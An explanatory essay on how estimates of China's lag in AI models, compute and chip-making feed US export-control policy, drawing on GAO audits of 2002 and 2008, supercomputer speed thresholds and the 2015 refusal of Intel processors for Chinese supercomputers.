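# How estimates of foreign AI capability inform export controls and lead-time arguments

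## How one country's lead over another is measured, and what export controls act on

Export controls limit which goods and technologies a country's firms may send abroad, and to whom. The United States applies them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2018 it has also used them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence, at first by keeping the most advanced chip-making machines out of the country and from 2022 by barring sales of the best AI chips. The case for these restrictions rests partly on estimates of how far behind China is.

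The case for export controls usually has four steps. Someone estimates how close the rival is, and the government restricts something the rival needs. If the restriction works, it lengthens the lead, which is the time between one country reaching a level of capability and another reaching the same level. Finally, the lead has to serve a purpose. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese ones, argues that the United States should avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up, so that democracies shape the rules for the technology. Other writers would use part of the lead, called the lead time, to make AI systems safe before a rival catches up. Any step can fail even if the others succeed. A government can estimate a rival's position correctly and still choose a control that has no effect, or gain a lead and never use it.

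### Models, compute and chip-making

"AI capability" can mean the quality of a country's best models, its compute (the processing power available to train and run AI), or its ability to make chips. A country's position can differ greatly across these three measures.

In a hypothetical example, Northland has 8 million AI chips and Southland has 1 million of the same power. Each trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. This takes 200,000 chips for three months, which is 2.5% of Northland's stock and 20% of Southland's. Southland's engineers start later, learn from what Northland's have published, and finish six months behind. Southland bought most of its chips abroad because its own factories can make only what Northland's made five years ago. Southland is therefore six months behind in models and five years behind in chip-making, and has one-eighth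 of Northland's compute. With that compute, it could train only five such models at once, compared with Northland's forty, and it has far fewer chips left over for serving users.

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the policy research institute RAND, estimated that the United States had 77% of AI compute and China 12%. It put China's best chips about four years behind but still expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year. On the index described below, they did not. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more" and that the main bottleneck was the capacity to manufacture advanced chips. By November 2026 Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in models and roughly sevenfold in compute.

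China can design competitive AI chips but cannot yet produce them in the volumes that frontier AI needs, according to JPMorganChase's client report *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The hardest step in chip-making is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch firm ASML makes almost all the advanced machines for it. The bank's analysts expect no serious Chinese competitor to ASML for at least a decade.

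### Months, points, generations and ratios

Analysts usually measure the lag between models in months, by taking a Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, does this with an index built from many benchmarks, or standard tests. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

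Uncertainty in Epoch's scores can change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 6 November 2025, scored 145.05. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had scored 146.76, so the lag was nearly seven months. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi extends up to 146.99. At that score, Kimi would beat o3, the comparison would shift to a model such as xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, and the lag would fall to about four months.

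The lead can also be measured in points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 that November, nine points above Kimi. Converting that gap into months requires assuming a rate of progress. The best American score rose by about one point a month between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, and at that rate the gap is about nine months. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be four and a half months.

The gap in points also depends heavily on the test. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 32.2% on cyberattack tests where the top American models averaged 76.2%. But Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), cited the joint US-UK government assessment of the model as showing a lag of about six months in cyber skills,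 and put China six to eight months behind overall. A month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a general performance gap of only 6%, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Converting either the cyberattack gap or the general gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test were rising.

Estimates differ even when they are all given in months. In the week of Kimi K3's release, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the lead at six to 12 months, while Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the model-ranking platform Arena, thought it had shrunk to two or three. Both figures come from a Bloomberg story summarised in Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026).

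Engineers measure progress in chip-making by generations of manufacturing technology, which have names such as 7 nanometres. If the leader brings in a new generation every two years, a country two generations behind is where the leader was four years ago. Catching up to the leader's current position may take that country much longer than four years if it cannot buy the machines, or less if it can copy a proven method. A country's position also depends on how many working chips it can produce. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that at 7 nanometres the yield, the share of chips from a production line that work, is below 50% at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

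Comparing finished chips produces another estimate of the lag. Huawei's Ascend 910C, from 2024, has about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 from the same year, according to Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia's H100 was already faster than the Huawei chip in 2022, so on peak speed alone the lag is at least two years. RAND put it at four years for much the same chips.

For whole countries, the usual measure is the compute ratio, which is one country's total AI compute divided by another's. Because chips differ, analysts first convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but warns that a chip also needs memory and fast links to other chips. Published ratios vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes about five to one, and Wang assumes seven. Parrack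 (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, prefers nine. RAND's shares imply a little over six, although the same commentary also gives "roughly 10 times".

A compute ratio can be converted into a lead time by finding how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. With steady growth, that time in years is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled and OpenAI's quadrupled. The table also includes a slower case in which compute doubles each year.

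| Compute ratio | Compute doubles yearly | Compute triples yearly | Compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 7 to 1 | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 9 to 1 | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |

All of these are longer than the usual estimates of the lag in models. Chan says this is because Chinese developers make up part of the difference with more efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing rented overseas and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Parrack expects the ratio to matter more with time, because AI systems that do research themselves would turn extra compute directly into faster progress. Much of the later argument over lead time depends on this forecast about the conversion rate.

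### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods. A product's place on BIS's list of controlled items determines the reasons for controlling it and whether the exporter needs a licence, according to *Export Controls*, testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO (Christoff, 2002). Under the rules of that time, agencies had 30 days to review an application, and the whole process had to end within 90. The government relies on companies to judge whether a product needs a licence.

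Export rules for computers and chips set a control threshold, a technical level above which an item needs a licence. Manufacturers can design products that fall just below it. After the 2022 chip controls, Nvidia slightly modified existing chips to create the A800 and H800, which it could still sell to China. RAND attributes this to errors in the government's specification.

Other restrictions apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, but a listed company can still get those goods through an unlisted one. RAND describes listed Chinese firms that built physical bridges to neighbouring, unlisted plants to use the chip-making equipment there, and a proxy company that ordered chips from TSMC on Huawei's behalf.

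Officials also have to consider foreign availability, which means that a buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere, so a control achieves little except lost sales. Both bills that Christoff reviewed would have let the Secretary of Commerce remove an item from the list on this ground without the agreement of the State or Defense departments. Estimates of foreign capability therefore become part of the licensing system. If an estimate shows China close behind, hawks can use it to argue for tighter controls, and sellers can use it to argue that controls are pointless. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has described China as "nanoseconds behind" America; Fortune (2025) noted that he may have a vested interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips there.

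Export controls act on goods. Limits on machinery slow chip-making, and limits on chips slow the growth of compute. They affect models only indirectly and after a delay, because a developer can keep using the chips it already has. Limits on shipments also do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data centre abroad, known as remote access. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026.

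### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence agencies can use secret sources, but outsiders seldom see their figures. The ChinaTalk analysts hope the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute. They add that officials cannot know how China uses that compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

Auditors such as the GAO can read the government's own files, so they can establish whether an agency had any analysis behind a decision, but not what a Chinese factory can produce. Even the agencies that license exports may not be able to check on goods after they reach China. Christoff reported a backlog of about 700 visits to check on American high-performance computers, because China restricted access to the sites that had received them.

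The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests American and foreign AI models, can run a model itself and combine results from several fields into one score. Its public comparisons cover only released models, which may skew the result. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported in January 2026 that Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had warned that the gap may be widening unseen because American firms keep many of their best models private. The warning deserves some weight because it comes from a Chinese competitor, but Tang was inferring what American companies had.

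Research groups estimate China's computing power from public evidence such as sales reports and customs records. Their totals can agree even when the components are very uncertain. One ChinaTalk analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented capacity and arrived at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that figure worked from the demand for computing and got 2.8 million, but conceded in the ChinaTalk follow-up that both might be wrong in ways that cancel out. For smuggled chips alone, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The central figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Estimates also depend on whether they include chips that Chinese companies use but do not own. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of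 the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute.

Companies know the most about their own operations. For example, Nvidia knows its orders, and AI developers can look for distillation in their own traffic. But companies also have the most to gain from a particular conclusion. As JPMorganChase points out, neither government nor the companies under it have much incentive to disclose progress or constraints.

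### What would have happened without the controls

Even an exact estimate of the lag, whether large or small, would not show whether export controls had worked. Their effect is the actual lag minus the lag that would have existed without them, and nobody can observe the second quantity. If China trails by seven months, it might have trailed by two without the controls, in which case they added five months, or it might have trailed by seven anyway, in which case they added nothing.

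A large lag can have causes other than export controls, such as a difference in spending. By Chan's figures, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Some of America's advantage in compute would exist even if BIS had never restricted chips. Conversely, RAND argues that we should expect competitive Chinese models even under effective controls, because a country short of compute can still concentrate what it has on a few important training runs, as Southland did.

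The AI Futures Project estimates that compute costs Chinese firms about 60% more than it would without the sanctions. This is the right comparison for judging the effect of the sanctions, but the price without them has to be modeled because that market never existed, and a higher price does not translate directly into months of delay.

Export controls may also affect the lead in models differently from the lead in chips, and these effects may change with time. Chan judges that the controls slowed China's AI development in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get, but also pushed Beijing to try much harder to build its own chip industry. If that is right, the controls could lengthen America's lead in models for some years while shortening its lead in chip-making.

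## Chip-making equipment and the two-generation rule, 2002 to 2008

In April 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, estimated that China was two years or less behind the United States in chip manufacturing, down from seven to ten years in 1986. Senior officials at the Commerce and Defense departments had told the GAO that the government used export licences to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial factories. If the GAO's estimate was right, the licences had not kept China that far behind.

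For the report, GAO-02-620, a team under Christoff interviewed more than 170 people in 2001 and early 2002 and visited chip plants in China.

### How the auditors measured the gap

The auditors compared feature size, the width of the smallest parts of a chip. Engineers then measured it in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Smaller features let manufacturers fit more components on a chip. Each generation cuts the feature size by about 28%, so a step from 0.18 to 0.13 micron counts as one generation. The table shows the smallest feature size produced in each country. The last row comes from the GAO's 2008 follow-up, and the last column applies the 28% rule to the two sizes.

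| Year | United States (microns) | China (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 1.1 |

By these figures, the gap widened until the mid-1990s, and China did all its catching up over the next seven years or so, while foreign chip companies were building plants there.

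American factories were making 0.18-micron chips in 1999, and China's reached that size in 2001 or 2002. This lag of two to three years is slightly longer than the GAO's figure of "two years or less." The GAO's figure matches a gap of one generation, which lasts one and a half to two years.

The Defense Department disputed the latest Chinese figure. It cited a November 2001 press release in which SMIC, then a new company, gave its feature size as 0.25 micron. That would put China two generations behind, the gap the practice was meant to maintain. The auditors replied that SMIC's own managers had confirmed 0.18. The American figure was also disputable, since an expert at the Naval Research Laboratory thought that the commercial state of the art in 2001 was still 0.18 micron. If both China and the United States were at 0.18, there was no gap. The estimate could therefore range from zero to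 two generations, depending on which experts and company statements one believed.

Defense also cited a 2001 RAND study that put China six to eight years behind. Christoff's team replied that the study used data from 1997. The gap in the table that year was three and a half generations, or about five to seven years, so RAND's figure may have been roughly right then and badly out of date by 2001.

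### What feature size leaves out

Feature size is a poor guide to yield. Suppliers had designed the machines in China's newest plants for features of 0.25 to 0.18 micron, and manufacturing experts told the auditors that careful tuning could let some of them make 0.13-micron features. But more chips fail at smaller sizes, and at some point the falling yield raises the cost. Defense added that tuning makes transistors faster but doesn't fit many more of them into the same area. Fitting many more takes a new generation of lithography machines.

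The measure also does not account for volume. SMIC planned to make 45,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once), but Defense said that SMIC and two other new plants had no significant production in 2001. The smallest feature size at the five older plants on the auditors' list was 0.3 micron, about two and a half generations behind the United States. Chinese customers had little use for the newest chips, since 87% of the country's demand was for chips with features of 0.6 micron or larger.

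Most important for export controls, feature size does not show who made the machines. All eight of China's newest major plants were joint ventures or wholly foreign-owned, and Chinese-made equipment was not good enough for a modern factory. The GAO had measured what factories in China could do with imported tools. If the suppliers had stopped selling, China's position would have been much worse, but the GAO did not estimate it.

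### An unwritten practice

No regulation contained the two-generation limit or otherwise tied the permitted technology to the state of the art. Under the export rules, officials generally approved sales to China and reserved extended review or refusal for items that would contribute directly and significantly to particular military missions, such as anti-submarine warfare or air superiority.

The Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration described the practice to the auditors in March 2001 and confirmed it in January 2002, after leaving office. An official who ran the Defense Department's technology security directorate also described it. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a congressional commission that the objective "is not being met".

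When the GAO sent its draft to the departments of Commerce, Defense and State, all three denied having any such policy and said they judged each application on its facts. Yet Commerce conceded in its detailed comments that it limited "certain exports" to two generations behind the state of the art, and that it had made exceptions for the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies. William Reinsch, a former under secretary for export administration, later wrote in CSIS's *Export Control* that keeping adversaries one or two generations behind had been American policy for at least 25 years. The departments seem to have been distinguishing written policy from what officials did.

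The State Department cited a counterexample to the two-generation rule: the government had licensed 0.25-micron equipment for a plant that Motorola owned in Tianjin. The auditors replied that 0.25 micron was two generations behind 0.13. But by their own figures, 0.25 micron had been the American frontier in 1997, so whether the licence fitted the rule depends on when officials granted it. The exception for American-owned plants had another weakness, which was that ownership could change, as it did when Motorola sold the Tianjin plant to SMIC in 2003.

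The auditors mainly complained that nobody had done the analysis to justify two generations, or any other number. Commerce had not completed a study of foreign availability for chip-making equipment since 1987, and it had never examined what the controls cost American equipment makers. A Defense directive required a yearly assessment of how technology transfers affected US security, but neither department had assessed the combined effect of chip-related sales to China. Since 1996, Defense had also made no substantive updates to the chip equipment section of its list of militarily critical technologies.

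The departments answered that their staff kept up through industry briefings, contacts with other governments and the press. Commerce pointed out that no company had asked for a foreign availability study. Companies told the GAO that they had not asked because the last attempt took several years and was out of date when it appeared. American commercial officers in Shanghai, the centre of China's chip industry, had lacked the resources to finish their own study and welcomed the GAO's visit as a chance to learn about the industry.

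Licensing was loose in practice. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000 the government approved 65% of applications to sell chip-making equipment to China and returned another 26% without a decision. It refused less than 1% by value. Approved licences usually carried conditions, such as a limit on the feature size of the chips the buyer could make, but American officials in China had not checked any chip-making equipment in five years. Most of the visits that China allowed were to computers that no longer needed a licence, because the government had since raised the speed above which one was required.

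State made the best argument for the existing system, which was that without any controls China would have obtained better equipment sooner and with fewer restrictions on its use. The auditors declined to speculate. They had shown that China's gap was smaller than the practice was meant to maintain, but the controls could still have slowed China down.

The GAO could not identify any new policy that resulted from the 2002 estimate. It recommended formal assessments, new controls or alternatives to them, and a report to Congress and industry. It closed all three recommendations as not implemented after Commerce wrote in May 2006 that it had not started the assessments.

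### Why other exporters did not follow

American export licensing could hold China back only if other countries refused the same sales. Governments coordinated their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that 33 countries, including Japan and the main European suppliers, had joined by 2002. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, had required members to agree unanimously before any of them exported listed goods to China or the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar, founded in 1996, let each government decide for itself.

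The members informally agreed that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea needed special scrutiny, but only the United States saw Chinese purchases of chip-making equipment as a threat. They shared no information about exports for 97% of the electronic items on their lists, so nobody could add up what China was buying.

Wassenaar also lacked a "no undercut" rule, under which members would agree not to approve a sale that another member had recently refused. In May 1998 the United States stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a machine for making specialised semiconductors to a research institute in Hebei, because the institute might divert it to military use. Aixtron, a German company, then sold the institute an equivalent machine. Emcore had lost a sale worth several million dollars, and Washington protested to Berlin.

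A delayed licence could have the same result as a refusal. In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine from ETEC, a Californian company, to make the patterned plates used in lithography. The licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic in Sweden. Commerce later approved the sale to SMIC of a more advanced ETEC model.

Other governments could not infer a two-generation rule from the official control threshold either. The Wassenaar and American lists required a licence for equipment that could make features of 0.50 micron or smaller, but Japan, European countries and the United States were all granting licences for equipment at least two generations more advanced than that.

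Industry representatives told the auditors that China could buy everything it needed to make chips from non-American suppliers. They had an interest in saying so because they wanted looser controls, but the Emcore and ETEC cases support their claim. Commerce replied that there were few suppliers, all in Wassenaar countries. This suggests that joint controls could have worked if the governments had agreed about China, but they did not.

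### The 2008 follow-up

Christoff's second report, GAO-08-1095, appeared in September 2008. By then China's most advanced chip company was making chips with 65-nanometre features, while American companies had reached 45 nanometres. The auditors put the gap at one generation, or one to two years. Both countries had advanced by about three generations since 2001. In 2002 the Defense Department had projected from the trend that China would match the state of the art by 2008, but the trend did not continue.

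This time the auditors included more information that feature size does not capture. An industry association estimated that in 2006, 82% of China's production capacity was for chips four to seven generations old, and only about 7% of its output was within one generation of the frontier. Foreign suppliers received nearly 97% of what chip makers in China spent on equipment. Spending on Chinese-made tools had more than doubled since 2003, but only to $56 million, and China had no domestic source of lithography machines. SMIC planned to reach 45 nanometres with technology licensed from the American company IBM. The one-generation gap therefore described China's best factory, which relied on foreign machines. The typical factory was far behind, and a factory using only Chinese equipment could not have made advanced chips.

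Washington had meanwhile made some exports easier. In June 2007 Commerce introduced the Validated End-User programme, which let approved companies in China receive specified items without a licence for each sale. Commerce expected this to help trade and give its staff more time to examine less familiar buyers. A committee from several departments examined each applicant's record, its links with other companies and whether it could show that it used the goods for civilian purposes. Approval had to be unanimous and lasted until the committee revoked it, whereas an ordinary licence generally ran for two years.

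Commerce approved the first five companies in October 2007, and three of them could receive chip-making equipment or materials: SMIC, Hua Hong NEC and the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials, an American equipment maker. Both reports had defined the gap by SMIC's progress. Under the programme, Commerce judged buyers mainly on their behaviour, with technical limits as a secondary condition for particular companies. A buyer could therefore qualify for easier access when it was only one generation behind the frontier, well inside the margin officials had described in 2001.

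Commerce relied on record reviews and visits to the companies' sites instead of the checks that followed some licensed shipments. The auditors objected that it had started the programme without China's agreement to those visits. In October 2007 China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control inspections without its permission, and asked Washington not to approve more companies until the two governments had settled the terms. The American export control officer in Beijing told the auditors in March 2008 that she knew of no procedures for the visits. The GAO recommended suspending the programme until there was an agreement and procedures for the visits.

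Commerce called the report's premise incorrect. It said that a classified understanding from 2004 already covered all export-control inspections in China, and that officials could adapt existing general procedures to each company. The auditors accepted that the understanding might serve as a stopgap. But it required a statement from the Chinese government for shipments, the kind of paperwork the programme was supposed to remove, and some suppliers had kept using ordinary licences to avoid that requirement. The procedures for choosing which companies to visit were still a draft, and Commerce would not give the auditors a copy.

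The programme had covered little equipment by June 2008. Only one of the three companies had received anything under it, and it accounted for about 6% of American exports of chip-making equipment to China. In January 2009 the two governments reached a classified agreement on visits, and Christoff's office closed its recommendations as implemented. Commerce officials said they had begun the visits.

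The GAO had also softened one of its earlier criticisms. Commerce still had no formal study of foreign availability, but the GAO now considered its use of information from industry and the public sufficient. For a 2007 rule on military buyers, for example, Commerce had cut the list of controlled items from 47 to 31 after asking, among other things, what China could get elsewhere. No one had yet studied the effect of equipment sales on US security, and in July 2008 Defense dropped its requirement for a yearly assessment.

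### A limit that moves

A rule that keeps a country two generations behind lets it have better technology whenever the leader improves. Chips two generations behind have features about 1.9 times as large as the leader's. The permitted level was therefore 0.35 micron in 1999, 0.25 in 2001 and about 0.09 in 2008. Nobody had decided that China should have denser chips, but the rule allowed chips in 2008 with roughly eight times as many transistors in the same area as those allowed in 2001.

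Some officials wanted the limit to move. Reinsch and Emily Benson, in the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), call the old controls "a deliberate moving target". American companies used revenue from older equipment to develop the next generation, while China, able to buy the older equipment, had less reason to develop its own. Reinsch, whose former office ran the policy, thinks it was effective for a long time but lost much of its value once China's leaders committed themselves to technological independence. By September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was saying that a lead of "a couple of generations" was no longer enough, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

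The moving limit suits a commercial race better than a military one, because many weapons use old chips. The F-22 fighter, still in testing in 2002, relied on a processor with 0.8-micron features, and the Defense Department classed any manufacturing capability finer than 0.7 micron as militarily critical. The two-generation limit of 0.25 micron was about three generations more advanced than that threshold. Even if perfectly enforced, the limit would have let China make chips with finer features than the F-22's, although defense experts told the auditors that China had trouble turning good components into working weapons.

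Officials also need a lot of information to apply the rule. They have to know where the frontier is and what the best Chinese factories are producing, and in 2001 the experts disagreed about both. They have to know what a machine can do after a skilled engineer has tuned it, because equipment sold for one generation of chips may be able to produce the next. They also have to know what Japanese and European companies will sell, and they need inspectors who can check whether buyers keep to the conditions.

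Estimates of foreign chip-making capability go out of date quickly. When a generation lasts 18 months to two years, a three-year-old estimate can be wrong by as much as two generations, the entire lead the rule was supposed to protect. A fixed threshold is easier to administer because officials need to know only what a machine can do. But it covers more of the market as technology advances, so the cost to exporters grows.

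## Supercomputer speed limits and the 2015 refusal of Intel processors

Export controls on computers use a speed threshold. Officials choose a formula for measuring speed and then set the threshold, which they have to keep revising because a speed that only supercomputers reach one year can be ordinary in business servers a few years later. Between 1993 and January 2002, American presidents changed the threshold seven times and raised it almost a thousandfold.

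Until 2006, US export controls measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated this figure from the computer's design, without running a program, so it did not show how fast the machine would do any particular job. Exporters could sell computers of any speed to Western Europe and Japan without a licence. They needed a licence to sell machines above a threshold speed to a middle group that included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, and they could sell almost nothing to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

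### The analysis missing in 2002

A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in the speed limit to Congress on three points: whether foreign countries could supply such computers, what their military uses were, and how those uses would affect American security. In August 2002 Christoff's team at the GAO published GAO-02-892, an audit of the latest justification. The auditors found that the justification focused on foreign availability and assessed it incorrectly.

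The president's report had predicted that servers running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, each with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten manufacturers. The auditors contacted them and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys, an American company, was making such a server. None of the five foreign companies on the list could yet supply one.

The prediction came from the computer industry. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs, had asked for a higher threshold in August 2001. Commerce held meetings and looked at manufacturers' websites but did no formal study of foreign availability. Its officials told the auditors that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

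The old threshold had not blocked many sales either. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

The president's report contained little about military uses beyond the statement that the US government used computers in virtually all military work. The GAO found from Defense Department information that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's computing needs. Defense officials said they had chosen the level based on the market and what they thought they could control. They kept no inventory of military applications and doubted that anyone could compile one.

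The analysis of national security was weaker still. According to the president's report, fast computers would be of little use to countries without experience of them, but it did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded in 2001 that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would help Chinese weapons designers look for gaps in their nuclear programme. The old threshold was already far above that level, so China could already buy useful machines freely. The increase let it buy faster ones, which Defense officials expected to solve harder design problems sooner.

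The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but defended the decision. A buyer can link many small computers into a cluster, and a limit on single machines does not prevent this. State added that weapons designers could do most of their work on uncontrolled computers, only somewhat more slowly. The GAO had written in December 2000 that clustering made the controls ineffective. In 2002 it answered that clusters were slower and harder to operate, citing an October 2001 Defense Department study that found they did not match the performance of complete systems from American vendors. This was a good reason to think that the old threshold still put China at some disadvantage, but a weaker reason to think that the disadvantage would last, since engineers were getting better at building clusters and State suspected that some of the restricted countries were among the best at it.

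### Adjusted Peak Performance

All parties agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure, but the 1998 law required the government to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced it in April 2006, after the Wassenaar countries had agreed on a new formula. According to the bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula counted simple operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for video and sound. This could overstate their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and had more value for national security.

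The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only calculations on long, precise numbers, of the kind that scientific simulations need. It then weights them by the type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

Here V is the peak speed of a machine's vector processors and N that of all its other processors, both in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). BIS set the first threshold at 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reaches at 0.83 teraflops and a non-vector machine at 2.5. The weights are rough averages over a range of programs. In 2002 State told the GAO that Wassenaar members would never accept a measure based on adjusted calculations per second, but they agreed to this one three years later.

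One published reason for setting the threshold at 0.75 WT was that Chinese clusters already appeared on the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. This observation of what China had built was a reason to stop controlling machines below that threshold. It also supported State's point about clusters.

BIS then raised the threshold repeatedly. Its *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) raised it from 0.75 to 1.5 WT in June 2011, and further increases brought it to 8.0. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it to 12.5, and the export-control trade journal WorldECR (2017) reported a rise to 16 the following year. In March 2023, BIS raised it from 29 to 70. Over 17 years, the threshold had risen more than ninetyfold, doubling about every two and a half years.

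The reasons for the 2023 increase were mostly commercial. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that large servers were approaching 29 WT and would exceed it with the next generation of processors, while banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more of them. BIS expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the new figure only kept pace with the technology. A threshold adjusted in this way follows what manufacturers sell, so it can stay in force for decades without anyone estimating how far behind China is.

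### Tianhe-2 and the refused licence

China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013 and held first place on six consecutive TOP500 lists. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, built it with about 80,000 Intel processors. It ran at 33 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops) on the ranking's test. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* reported a plan to raise its speed to more than 110 petaflops with newer Intel chips.

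A speed limit on complete computers could not have stopped Tianhe-2, because NUDT imported the parts and assembled them in China, much as the State Department had warned builders of clusters would. With a theoretical peak of 54 petaflops, the whole machine would have scored many thousands of times the 1.5 WT threshold that BIS had set in 2011. But even the faster of its two types of Intel processor, the Xeon Phi, had a peak of only about 1 teraflop. At the higher weight of 0.9, one Xeon Phi would score about 0.9 WT, which is below the threshold.

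The US government therefore turned to controls on particular buyers and uses. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese computer maker. Intel applied for the licence and Commerce refused it, according to a company statement quoted in *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (The Register, 2015). Intel gave no date for the refusal, which became public in April 2015.

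On 18 February 2015, between Intel's notification and that news, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NUDT and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, on the Entity List. Its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that NUDT had used American parts to build Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, and that the government believed both were used for "nuclear explosive activities". BIS published no evidence for this belief. It promised to review applications to supply the four organisations case by case, but set a presumption of denial for the seven Pakistani and Emirati entries in the same notice.

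The US government refused the Intel processors because it objected to what China was doing with the computers, so it did not need an estimate of China's lag. The objection would have been the same if Tianhe-2 had ranked tenth. A restriction of this kind can succeed even if China builds a faster machine elsewhere, as long as the weapons designers lose something they needed, but outsiders cannot judge whether they did.

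The Register predicted at the time that the refusal would slow Chinese supercomputing only slightly and push the Chinese government to spend more on its own processors. Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) also predicted that it would stimulate Chinese processor development. The Register cited Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, who had come to oppose tight MTOPS limits while in office because they hurt the American computer industry on which the agency depended.

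### Whether the refusal produced the Chinese processor

Fourteen months after the news of the refusal, a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. TOP500's *June 2016* (2016) reported that all its processors were "designed and made in China". This seemed to prove the critics right sooner than expected.

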